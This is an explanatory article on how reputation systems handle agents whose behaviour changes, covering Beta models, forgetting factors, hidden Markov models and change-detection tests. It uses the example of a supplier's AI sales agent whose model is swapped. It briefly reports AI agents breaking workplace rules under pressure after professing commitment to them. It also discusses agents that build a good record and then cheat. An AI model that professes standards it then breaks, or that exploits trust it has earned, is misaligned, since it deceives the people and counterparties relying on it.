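# Outdated beliefs about other agents and how reputation systems handle changed behavior

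## What records of past conduct are for and how they go out of date

People, firms and computer programs that deal with each other more than once usually keep some record of how it went and use it to decide whom to trust next time. Credit histories and eBay sellers' feedback pages are examples. When observers share what they have learned, the result is a reputation, an estimate of how a party is likely to behave. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists all study reputation, and they call any person, firm or program that acts an "agent". They all face the difficulty that an agent may have changed since the evidence was collected.

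Suppose a manufacturer buys parts through a purchasing agent, a program that places orders without a person approving each one. The purchasing agent has 200 dealings on file with a supplier's sales agent, also a program, and all 200 went well. The supplier then replaces the sales agent's language model (the AI system that produces its text and choices) but keeps the same name, account and address for orders. The purchasing agent still has 200 good dealings on file, all with the old model. If the new model behaves differently, the purchasing agent now holds a stale belief, one that fit the sales agent's past behavior but doesn't fit its present behavior.

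How much this should worry the buyer seems to depend on the models. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, loaded one written persona, with the same memories and rules, onto three different models and pressed each to break workplace rules. The models complied between 93.8% and 97.1% of the time. The gap between models exceeded the variation between two runs of the same model for only two of the three pairs. Those gaps were small (3.3 and 2.5 percentage points), and the 2.5-point one only just reached statistical significance. But every model in every run expressed a strong commitment to the rules beforehand, so a buyer who only asked the new agent about its standards would have learned nothing.

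### Identity, record, rule and decision

Any system that bases trust on past conduct has four parts: an identity, the record attached to it, a rule that turns the record into an estimate, and a decision based on that estimate. These parts are worth separating because each goes out of date in a different way. *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (Hazard and Singh, 2009) makes a related distinction between an update function, which gives an agent's new reputation after each action, and a payoff function, which gives the reward the agent can expect for an action at its current reputation.

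An identity goes stale when its name is still in use but no longer refers to whatever earned the record. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on a public blockchain, has separate registries for identity and reputation, and it represents each agent's identity as a token that one owner can transfer to another. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer objected that an agent's registered signature does not include its language model, which can greatly affect how the agent behaves. An unbroken conversation is not much better proof of identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents dropped the character their operators had given them once their standing instructions stopped asserting it, even with 15 turns of earlier conversation still in context. Some carried on an apparently normal exchange while identifying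 themselves as the underlying model.

A record lists things that happened, which remain true but can lose relevance. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) warn in *The Beta Reputation System* that old feedback may not be relevant to an agent that has since changed its behavior. A record can also go out of date because nobody adds recent dealings to it.

The choice of rule matters because two rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same record. eBay uses two side by side. According to Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, a seller's feedback score is positive ratings minus negative ones over all past transactions, while the "percent positive" figure beside it covers only the last twelve months. If a seller has 1,000 older positive ratings and has received ten good and ten bad ones in the last twelve months, the score is still 1,000 but the percentage is 50.

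Decisions go out of date when nobody revisits them. Suppose the purchasing agent stopped inspecting deliveries after the fiftieth good one. Even if its estimate of the supplier later dropped, the parts would still go uninspected until something prompted a review of that decision.

### The Beta model

The simplest rule with a statistical basis is the Beta model, which estimates an agent's success rate from counts of good and bad outcomes:

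$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 come from the model's starting assumption, or prior, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability of a given rate θ is proportional to θ^s(1 − θ)^f. Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution, and its average is the formula above. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer gets 1/2. Jøsang and Ismail give an example with seven good outcomes and one bad, which results in 8/10, or 0.8.

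The whole distribution shows how uncertain an estimate is, which its average alone does not. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, point out that one good outcome in two and 100 in 200 suggest the same probability but deserve very different confidence. The Beta model gives an estimate of 0.5 for both records, but the standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is about 0.22 for the small record and 0.035 for the large one.

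For the supplier with 200 good dealings, the estimate is 201/202, or 0.995, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The purchasing agent still holds this estimate the morning after the swap, and is about as sure of it as it has ever been. If the new model delivers properly only 60% of the time, then after ten dealings, six good and four bad, the estimate is 207/212, still almost 0.98. It takes about 64 dealings, about 26 of them failures, to bring the estimate down to 0.9, and nearly 200 dealings to bring it down to 0.8.

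The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the model's assumption that each agent has one success rate that never changes, which ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) single out in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. If that were true, the order of events would carry no information, so the formula ignores it. A supplier with ten failures followed by 200 successes scores 0.948, the same as one with 200 successes followed by ten failures, although most people would rather deal with the first.

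### Predicting conduct and giving a reason to behave well

A record of past conduct helps others predict what an agent will do. It also gives the agent a reason to behave well, since others will look the behavior up later. Hazard and Singh connect these two functions to two things a buyer cannot see. One is the seller's type, meaning traits such as skill that the seller can hardly change; economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. The other is the seller's effort, which creates the problem of moral hazard. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, illustrate both with a chef. Diners learn by eating whether the chef has a talent for exciting recipes. The chef also chooses between fresh ingredients and cheap ones, and diners' beliefs about that choice are beliefs about what the chef finds worthwhile.

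The supplier presents both problems. The purchasing agent can discover the new model's dispositions only through experience. But the supplier's managers chose that model, perhaps a cheaper one, and their choice depends on whether they expect buyers to notice.

Much of the technical work on trust uses records only to identify an agent's type. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that incentives and sanctions do not affect an agent's trustworthiness, so their method sorts good agents from bad ones and does not try to make anyone behave better. In real markets, ratings also seem to do a good deal to improve behavior. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a market after a change that made buyers' ratings less biased. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. More sellers should have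 left if better ratings had worked mainly by driving out bad ones, so the result fits better with sellers who stayed and tried harder.

The standard model of how records create incentives is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the buyer and the supplier choose at the same time whether to cooperate (pay promptly, ship good parts) or defect (withhold payment, ship bad parts). The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

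| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier gains by defecting whether the buyer cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same holds for the buyer. A single round between self-interested players therefore ends with 1 each, though both would prefer 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces repeated play to the game's origin in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row.

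The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It deters defection only if the players are likely enough to meet again. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. If another round follows with probability δ, the defection gains nothing when 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which means δ of at least two thirds. Defecting forever is less tempting with these payoffs and gains nothing once δ reaches one half.

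Tit for tat keeps a record with a single entry, the other player's last move. That entry can be out of date for no more than a round, whereas the purchasing agent with the undiscounted Beta model needed 64 dealings to lower its estimate by a tenth. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident breaks the cycle. A single entry is also a poor basis for prediction, because after one late delivery, a supplier that is nearly always punctual looks the same as one that never is.

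### Drift, switch, replacement and betrayal

An agent can behave erratically without having changed. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes an AI agent that on one occasion books a flight home for after a conference's final session, and on another books one for the morning of the final day because it is on sale. When an agent does change, the right response depends on how it has changed.

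*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies opponents by how much their strategies can change from one round to the next. Some never change, some drift by less than a small fixed amount each round, and some switch strategies with no limit on the size of the change. Replacement and deliberate betrayal need separate treatment because they are distinguished by their causes.

An AI agent's behavior can drift while its name and model stay the same. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. The agent's behavior did not return to where it had started, because the memories remained. When an agent drifts as its memories build up, the record of its past conduct becomes inaccurate gradually.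 Last week's entries are nearly right and last year's are less so. It therefore makes sense to give entries less weight as they age, for instance through a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of all older evidence whenever a new observation arrives.

ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches between a normal service mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. In a numerical version, the agent has a 1% chance of leaving its good state at each step, so good spells last 100 steps on average, and in the bad state 95% of interactions fail. Because the change happens at a definite date, the buyer does better to find that date and start a new count than to gradually discount older evidence, which only blends two modes that have little to do with each other. The buyer should probably keep the old count too, since the agent may switch back.

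Replacement includes cases like the supplier's overnight change or the sale of an account to a new owner. Somebody knows the date of the change, and if they announce it, the buyer doesn't need statistics to find it. It is still unclear how well the predecessor's 200 dealings predict the successor's behavior. The mixed results that Kang and colleagues obtained are a reason to try the new version on something small, rather than keep the whole record or throw it out.

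Betrayal is different because the record may have been accurate until the betrayal itself. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, though the buyer became suspicious in time. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. Tadelis uses a simple game to show why it can be rational to build a good record before cheating. A buyer pays $15 in advance for an item worth $25 to the buyer, and shipping it costs the seller $5. An opportunistic seller who will trade twice, a month apart, can cheat at once and collect $15, or deliver the first time for a $10 profit and cheat the second time for $15. Waiting pays better if the seller values a dollar next month at more than about 33 cents today. An honest seller also delivers the first time, so when the prospect of future business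 keeps the opportunist honest, the buyer can't use that first delivery to tell the two apart or predict whether the second item will arrive.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital, since a better and longer track record attracts more business and so leaves more to steal when the agent decides to cheat. Neither discounting old evidence nor testing for change protects the victim, because nothing in the earlier outcomes reveals the plan. The remedy has to make cheating unprofitable, for example by capping the size of any single order or requiring a deposit that a cheating seller forfeits. Gatta and colleagues also point out that deposits can make honest business more expensive.

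A purchasing agent that sees 200 successes and then a failure cannot tell from those outcomes alone whether the supplier's agent has switched modes, been replaced without announcement, started to cheat or just had bad luck. Information from other sources helps more than studying the outcomes further. A notice of a new model version would suggest replacement, and a failure on the largest order the supplier had ever received would be a reason to suspect cheating.

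## Discounting evidence by age

A purchasing agent can guard against possible changes in a supplier's behavior, without knowing their cause, by giving older outcomes less weight. Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system does this with a forgetting factor, a number *r* between 0 and 1. With r = 0.9, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on.

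### The Beta model with a forgetting factor

The rule needs only two running totals, *S* for discounted successes and *F* for discounted failures. Each new outcome shrinks both totals and then adds 1 to one of them:

$$\text{after a success: } S \leftarrow rS + 1,\quad F \leftarrow rF$$

$$\text{after a failure: } S \leftarrow rS,\quad F \leftarrow rF + 1$$

$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{S + 1}{S + F + 2}$$

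If r is 1, old outcomes keep their full weight and this is the ordinary Beta model. If r is 0, only the last outcome counts, much as in tit for tat.

ElSalamouny and colleagues work through an example with r = 0.5, in which five successes are followed by a failure. After the five successes, S is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.94, and the estimate is 2.94/3.94, or 0.75. Without discounting it would be 6/7, or 0.86. After the failure, S halves to 0.97 and F rises to 1, so the discounted estimate drops to just under 0.5, while the undiscounted one drops only to 6/8, or 0.75. With discounting, one failure therefore cancels out five successes, which is about right if the agent has switched to a worse pattern but a large overreaction if it had bad luck.

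Discounting also limits how much evidence an observer can accumulate. The weights 1, r, r² and so on add up to at most 1/(1 − r), however long the record gets. This limit is the record's effective sample size, the number of fresh observations that would carry the same weight. For r = 0.9 it is 10, and the prior's two imaginary observations bring the total to 12. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the total at ten in their discussion, but the formula they prove gives 12.) Even an agent with a perfect record therefore can't score above 11/12, or 0.917. Jøsang and Ismail point out that the forgetting factor sets this ceiling, which falls to 2/3 when only the last outcome counts.

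With discounting, the estimate for the supplier with 200 good dealings is 0.917 instead of 0.995, and its standard deviation is nearly 8 percentage points instead of half a point. But the purchasing agent notices the swap much sooner. If the new model delivers properly 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.8 after about four dealings on average, compared with nearly 200 without discounting. The discounted estimate never settles, however, and eventually fluctuates around 0.58, typically by about 0.09 in either direction, depending on how the last few deliveries went.

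### Agents that switch between states

To work out when discounting improves predictions, ElSalamouny and colleagues needed an agent whose true success rate they knew at every moment, so they used a hidden Markov model. The agent is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate. Between interactions, it stays in the same state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. Observers see the agent's successes and failures but not its state.

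Their test agent has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Its stability is the probability that it stays in the same state, and if it leaves, it is equally likely to move to any of the other three. They derived an exact formula for the expected squared difference between the discounted Beta estimate and the true chance of success in the next interaction, once the record is long. The table applies this formula to four levels of stability and gives the square root of the result, which is on the same scale as the success rates.

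| Stability | Average stay in a state | Best r | Error at best r | Error at r = 0.99 | Error as r approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 interactions | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 interactions | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 100 interactions | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 interactions | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

At a stability of 0.25, the agent is equally likely to move to any of the four states, regardless of its current one. Its chance of success next time is therefore always one half, the average of the four rates. Its last few outcomes describe a state it has probably already left, so the best way to estimate that average is to count the whole record equally. ElSalamouny and colleagues also found that r close to 1 worked best in all the cases they plotted with a stability of 0.4 or less.

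Discounting improves the estimate once the agent tends to keep its current behavior. At a stability of 0.99, the undiscounted estimate stays near 50%, while the agent's current success rate is 0%, 30%, 70%, or 100%. Discounting with r = 0.87 cuts the typical error from 0.38 to 0.14.

The best memory is surprisingly short. An agent with a stability of 0.99 stays in a state for 100 interactions on average, but r = 0.87 gives an effective sample size of fewer than eight. A short memory is enough because the four states have very different success rates, so a few outcomes usually show roughly which one the agent is in. More similar success rates would require a longer memory. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec that sets r to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behavior stays the same. Here m would be 100 and r would be 0.99,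 which doubles the error.

Choosing r is hardest for very stable agents. If an agent never changes, it is best not to discount, and the error shrinks to zero. But at a stability of 0.999, the error is 0.08 with r = 0.95, 0.13 with r = 0.99 and 0.29 with r = 0.999. ElSalamouny and colleagues show that the error has no single limit as r and the stability both approach 1, because it depends on how fast each approaches 1. The error depends on how long the memory is compared with the agent's stay in a state, and near 1 a tiny change in r can greatly lengthen the memory (from 100 observations at 0.99 to 1,000 at 0.999).

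The record is little help in choosing r for a very stable agent, because the agent rarely switches and there is little evidence of how long its states last. An agent with a stability of 0.99 has a 13% chance of getting through 200 interactions without a switch, and one with a stability of 0.999 has an 82% chance. A purchasing agent that has seen 200 uneventful dealings can't rule out either stability, even though they call for quite different values of r.

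Instead of discounting old evidence, a reputation system can fit a hidden Markov model to the record. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, choose the model that makes the observed sequence of outcomes most probable and use it to predict the next outcome. This suits an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode, because the fitted model keeps a success rate for each mode and doesn't have to relearn it after each switch. They prove that the method minimizes the expected error if the record is long enough. However, someone has to choose the number of states, and the standard fitting algorithm can stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

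### The best discount for gradual drift

Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, describes the plain Beta model, with its fixed success rate, as a special case of a model that includes a law for how the rate moves from one step to the next. Suppose that the rate takes a small random step, up or down, before each interaction. The best discount then depends on a single ratio:

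$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the drift per interaction}}{\text{variance of the noise in one outcome}}$$

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) give the derivation in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*. It balances what the observer learns from each outcome against what drift makes obsolete. Let P be the variance of the observer's uncertainty about the current rate just before an outcome arrives, measured as a multiple of the noise variance. The best estimate moves a fraction K = P/(P + 1) of the way toward the new outcome, so it moves further when the observer is more uncertain. Seeing the outcome reduces the uncertainty to P(1 − K), which equals K. Drift then adds ρ to this before the next interaction.

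After many interactions the reduction and the addition cancel out, so P = K + ρ. Putting that into the expression for K gives K² + ρK − ρ = 0, and the positive solution is

$$K = \frac{-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho}}{2}$$

Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier outcomes by 1 − K, so updating this way is the same as discounting with r = 1 − K.

If a supplier delivers properly about 80% of the time, a single yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If that rate typically drifts by 0.02 per interaction, the drift variance is 0.0004, and ρ, the ratio of the two variances, is 0.0025. The newest outcome should then get a weight K of about 0.049, which makes r about 0.951 and the memory about 20 interactions. When ρ is this small, K is close to √ρ, and the memory is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the drift (0.4/0.02 = 20), so it should be about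 half as long for an agent that drifts twice as fast.

Even with the best discount, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09, and a longer record doesn't reduce the error because the success rate keeps changing. The result is only approximate for successes and failures because it assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with the success rate, and the success rate must stay between 0 and 1.

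Early in a relationship, a fixed r discounts too much. After two dealings there has been hardly any time for drift, so the best weights are almost equal. Donker van Heel and Shephard find that the mismatch takes longest to disappear when ρ is tiny.

Observers rarely know how fast an agent's behavior drifts. Given enough data, they can estimate the discount by checking which value would have best predicted each past outcome from the ones before it. Donker van Heel and Shephard turn this into a formal estimation method. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the discount as new evidence arrives, treating the agent's history like an adviser. They discount the history less if it predicts the latest behavior well and more if it predicts badly. Discounting it more also makes the new estimate less certain.

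Some agents may not have a learnable best discount factor. Wang and colleagues simulated several kinds of behavior and found it difficult to identify the best factor for agents that behaved randomly or alternated between good and bad every few steps. The best factor seemed to depend on chance details such as the random seed.

A reputation system can also keep separate long-term and recent estimates for each agent. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighing the contributions of AI agents that debate a question, does this with two records of quality. The recent record moves 30% of the way toward a new result that is worse than expected, but only 8% of the way toward a better one. Two very bad results are enough to halve it, but after an agent improves, it takes about nine good results to close half the gap.

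The recent record therefore gives a quick warning but a poor estimate of an agent's success rate. If each result were 1 or 0, an agent that steadily succeeded 80% of the time would have a recent record averaging about 0.52. The long-term record, which is a plain average apart from its starting value, doesn't have this bias. Comparing short-term and long-term behavior can also expose an agent that repeatedly builds a reputation and then exploits it, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). Formal tests for abrupt change develop this comparison further.

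### Windows and clock time

A window, which counts a fixed number of the most recent outcomes equally and ignores the rest, is easier to explain than a forgetting factor. The window that best matches r = 0.9 holds 19 outcomes. The discounted weights add up to only ten, but they are spread over many more outcomes, so random variation averages out as well as it would over 19 equally weighted ones. The average age of the evidence is also the same, nine interactions.

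Five interactions after a switch, the new behavior makes up 41% of the discounted evidence but only 26% of the window. By the nineteenth, the window contains only new behavior, while 14% of the discounted weight still comes from before the switch. A window-based estimate can also jump when an old failure drops out, even if the supplier's latest delivery was no different from the ones before it. The observer has to store every outcome in the window, but only S and F when using the forgetting factor.

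Both of these rules measure age in interactions, so a supplier's estimate does not change during two years without orders. A busy agent's evidence, on the other hand, loses weight too quickly. With r = 0.9 and 1,000 interactions a day, nearly all the weight falls on the last hour or so. The obvious fix is to discount by clock time, usually with a half-life, the time it takes for a piece of evidence to lose half its weight.

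When interactions are evenly spaced, the two kinds of discounting are equivalent. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the conversion for a newest-outcome weight K and a spacing Δt:

$$\tau = -\frac{\Delta t}{\ln(1 - K)}$$

Here τ is the time a weight takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, and the half-life is 0.69 times τ. For the drifting supplier, with K about 0.049 and one dealing a day, τ is 20 days and the half-life is about 14 days. With ten dealings a day, the same K gives a half-life of about 33 hours.

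Whether K should stay the same depends on what makes the agent change. An agent that learns from its own interactions may drift with each one, in which case K should stay the same. But if the cause is, say, staff turnover or software updates, drift depends on elapsed time, and at ten interactions a day the drift variance between consecutive interactions is a tenth of what it is at one a day. The drift formula then gives K of about 0.016, which is a memory of 64 interactions, or a little over six days. In this case a busier agent needs a memory that covers more interactions but fewer days, so neither a fixed r nor a fixed half-life suits every agent.

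### Cairn and its three-day half-life

Cairn is a reputation service in which AI agents look up and rate data sources, software tools and other agents. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe a scoring rule that combines the Beta model with a half-life of three days. Cairn stores two numbers for each agent, α and β, which both start at 1. When a rating arrives, the evidence collected so far first decays toward that starting point. If Δt is the number of days since the last update, then

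$$\alpha \leftarrow 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 1 + (\beta - 1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3}$$

Cairn then adds the new rating, which has a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w* that reflects how strong the evidence is (1 for direct use, 0.5 for inspection alone):

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + ws, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + w(1 - s)$$

When someone looks the agent up, Cairn brings the decay up to date and calculates an average, an effective sample size *n*, a confidence *c* and a final score:

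$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad n = \alpha + \beta - 2, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n + 3}, \qquad \text{score} = c\mu + \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

The last step pulls the score toward one half when there is little evidence. If a newcomer receives one full-weight rating of zero, the average falls to 1/3 but the final score falls only to 0.458, so a single hostile or mistaken rater can't lower the score much.

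Suppose an agent has just received 40 perfect ratings in quick succession, all at full weight, and then nobody uses it for nine days.

| Days idle | Effective sample size | Average | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The agent has done nothing wrong, but its evidence now counts as only five fresh ratings. After about 15 idle days, its confidence would fall below 0.3, the default level at which Cairn stops recommending an agent, although anyone who asked about it by name would still get a score. This is sensible if agents often change without notice, but a good agent has to stay in use to keep its score, since only other parties can supply ratings. In the simulated job market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which also uses a discounted Beta model,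 agents without work can stay current by training and taking a benchmark test, and the result goes into their public reputation.

Chard and colleagues also noticed that forgetting looks different to readers who keep a cached copy of the score. Cairn calculates the decay whenever someone reads the score but saves it only when a new rating arrives. A reader who checks live sees the idle agent's score fall gradually from 0.94 to 0.72. If a customer gives the agent a perfect rating on day nine, the live score rises to 0.75, but a reader with a cached copy sees it drop from 0.94 to 0.75, as if the perfect rating had lowered it. Chard and colleagues advise readers to treat each score as a dated observation and look it up again before acting on it.

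Bad records fade just as quickly. An agent with 40 ratings of zero would rise from 0.06 to 0.28 over the same nine idle days. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always answered wrongly. Cairn's rule, with slightly stronger shrinkage toward one half, caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. Once caught, an agent received few requests, so its bad evidence decayed until other agents tried it again, got wrong answers and marked it down once more. This cycle depends heavily on how requests are routed. The test was fairly easy, because a switch from always right to always wrong is the most visible change possible. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% would take many more ratings to notice, and with a three-day half-life the early ones might fade before enough had accumulated.

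Because Cairn discounts ratings by elapsed time, an agent's score depends on how busy it is as well as how good it is. With one perfect rating a day, the effective sample size never exceeds about 4.8, and the score never exceeds 0.72. With 40 perfect ratings a day, the score reaches 0.99. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* argues for keeping the score and the confidence as separate numbers, since a newcomer and a researcher with a long, mixed record can have the same expected value. Cairn returns both, so a careful reader can tell a rarely rated agent from a mediocre one, but a reader who ranks agents by score alone will favor the busy ones.

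The same paper argues that the rate of forgetting has to fit the setting. It contrasts posts on X, whose half-life can be minutes, with posts on Pinterest, where it can be months, and scientific papers, where it is years. A half-life of three days may suit software tools that thousands of agents use. But if a supplier ships once a month, each delivery would keep only about a thousandth of its weight by the time the next one arrived.

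## Detecting that an agent has changed

Discounting old evidence throws away useful information when an agent hasn't changed. The alternative is to count all evidence equally until a statistical test indicates that the agent's behavior has changed, and only then drop or down-weight the earlier evidence. It is difficult to distinguish a change in behavior from a run of bad luck.

### The cumulative-sum test

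The standard test is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It needs two success rates, one for normal behavior and one for the bad behavior it should catch. Suppose the supplier normally delivers properly 95% of the time and the purchasing agent wants to know if that falls to 60%. Each outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is at the bad rate than at the normal one:

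$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.05} = +2.08 \qquad \text{success: } \ln\frac{0.60}{0.95} = -0.46$$

The purchasing agent adds up the scores as outcomes arrive, but resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. An alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold, here 5. This is how a typical run might look after the supplier's success rate has fallen to 60%:

| Dealing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
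|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | good | bad | good | bad | good | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Sum** | 0 | 2.08 | 1.62 | 3.70 | 3.24 | 2.78 | 4.86 | 4.40 | 6.48 |

At the new rate, the sum rises by an average of 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.56, per dealing, so it takes about nine dealings to reach 5. Three failures in five dealings or four in eleven are enough. Crowder's *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM* describes similar designs for testing electronic components, which signal after two, three or four failures in a moving window.

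TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* explains that the reset at zero keeps old evidence from interfering with the test. Without the reset, the supplier's 200 good dealings would have driven the sum down to −92, and the alarm would have come roughly 174 dealings after the change instead of nine.

The reset also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is the last time the sum was at zero. In the table, that is after the first dealing. If the purchasing agent drops everything up to that point, four successes and four failures remain, and the Beta model gives 0.5, compared with 0.976 for the whole record. The estimate of 0.5 is a little low because the sum can leave zero or cross the threshold only on a failure, so the record kept after an alarm always begins and ends with a failure.

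A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The table gives averages for the same pair of success rates.

| Threshold | Delay after the change | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 dealings | 155 dealings |
| 5 | 9 dealings | 1,200 dealings |
| 8 | 15 dealings | over 20,000 dealings |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about two dealings of delay and makes false alarms almost three times as rare, which is worthwhile unless each bad delivery is very expensive. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, cites a proof by Moustakides that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

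That guarantee applies only to the two rates the user entered. If the supplier's success rate fell to 85%, failures would be three times as common, but the sum would still tend to fall back toward zero. It tends to rise only if the success rate is below about 82%. To catch smaller declines, the purchasing agent has to set the second rate closer to the first, and it then needs more dealings to tell the two rates apart.

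The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent. One bad batch of parts could spoil three deliveries in a row and set off the alarm without any lasting change at the supplier. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar issue for AI systems whose outputs depend on earlier ones, and suggests testing for a change in that dependence.

### Testing against the agent's own average

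A buyer often can't say in advance what rate a supplier would fall to. The Page-Hinkley test avoids this by comparing each outcome with the agent's own average so far. If $o_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar{o}_t$ is the average of the outcomes up to that point, the test tracks

$$d_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (o_t - \bar{o}_t + \delta)$$

and sounds an alarm when $d_T$ has fallen more than λ below its highest value so far. The tolerance δ makes the total creep upward while the agent performs as usual, so small dips don't add up.

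*Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) adds this test to the Beta model, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 12. These settings are cautious enough that if the supplier with 200 good dealings fell to a 60% success rate, the test would take nearly 40 more dealings to raise an alarm.

In the simulation, a buyer chose among ten sellers. Between 20% and 80% of the sellers alternated between a good success rate (0.7 to 0.9) and a bad one (0.1 to 0.3). After 100 practice dealings with sellers picked at random, the buyer always chose the seller with the highest estimate, until it had 500 successes. It stopped dealing with any seller the test flagged. Five patterns of change and four proportions of changing sellers gave 20 settings. The table shows the number of settings in which the Page-Hinkley version had a significantly lower or higher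 share of failed dealings than each rival.

| Rival method | Page-Hinkley better | No significant difference | Page-Hinkley worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta model | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Beta model with r = 0.8 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden Markov model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| RaPTaR (an adaptive window) | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The margins were mostly small. When 20% of the sellers turned bad once and stayed bad, 16.5% of dealings failed with the test, 17.1% with the forgetting factor and 17.8% with the plain Beta model. The comparison may also favor the test, because Parhizkar and colleagues tuned λ on one of the five patterns but kept the forgetting factor r at 0.8, which gives an effective sample size of only five. A longer memory might have narrowed the gap.

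The test version did worse than the forgetting factor only when 80% of the sellers turned bad and later recovered. It failed in 23.7% of dealings, compared with 21.5% for the forgetting factor, because a buyer that has dropped a seller for good can't benefit from its recovery. Parhizkar and colleagues also point out that a seller that gets worse may still be the best one available, so a buyer that drops it has to settle for one that is even less reliable. They suggest keeping such a seller until a comparable one is available, but did not test this.

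### Adaptive windows

An adaptive window of past outcomes grows while the agent's behavior looks consistent and shrinks when it doesn't. After each new outcome, the method tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part at many points. If the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older one.

Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment*, compared the average outcomes of the two parts. With $n_0$ older outcomes, $n_1$ newer ones and $n$ in total, the averages have to differ by more than

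$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

where δ, which they set to 0.2, controls how readily the method reports a change. For 200 successes followed by a success rate of 60%, the difference passes this limit after about 31 new dealings. The method is slower than the cumulative-sum test because it has to guard against false alarms at every possible split, and because nobody has told it what kind of change to look for.

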